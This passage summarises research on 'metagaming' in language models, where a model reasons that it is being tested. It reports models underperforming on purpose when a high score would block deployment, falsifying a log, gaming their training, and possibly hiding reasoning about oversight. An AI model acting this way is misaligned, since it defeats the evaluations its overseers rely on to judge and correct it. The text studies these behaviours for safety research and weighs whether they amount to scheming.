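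Metagaming became more common in tests of both capabilities and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. In one test, where the model had a motive to falsify a log, metagaming increased while the average length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain that increase.

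The increase also depended on incentives. In another test, the experimenters told the model that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a possible reason to underperform. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common during training in this test, but not when they told the model that a low score would prevent deployment.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that reasoning about training may be broadly useful for earning reward. If so, it wouldn't be overhead for training to remove. A model that works out what a hidden test checks can do better on that test, and the benefit may easily outweigh the few extra sentences of reasoning. The speed argument includes the time spent thinking about training but leaves out this possible benefit. However, a model that cares only about reward would benefit from this reasoning just as much as a schemer would.

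Later alignment training reduced this reasoning on some tests but not others. Between the end of the capabilities stage and the released model, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent on an impossible coding task. On the test about deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent.

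*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* discusses the same stage of training. Its author came to think it much more feasible than expected for models of that generation to discover strategies for gaming their training by the time alignment training began. This bears on how scheming could originate, because training can strengthen a strategy only after the model has tried something like it.

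None of this amounts to scheming. The model often reasoned about its score in the current conversation, but the study does not identify a long-term goal behind that reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour. Even the steep fall on the log test is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped reasoning about oversight or may only have stopped writing that reasoning down.
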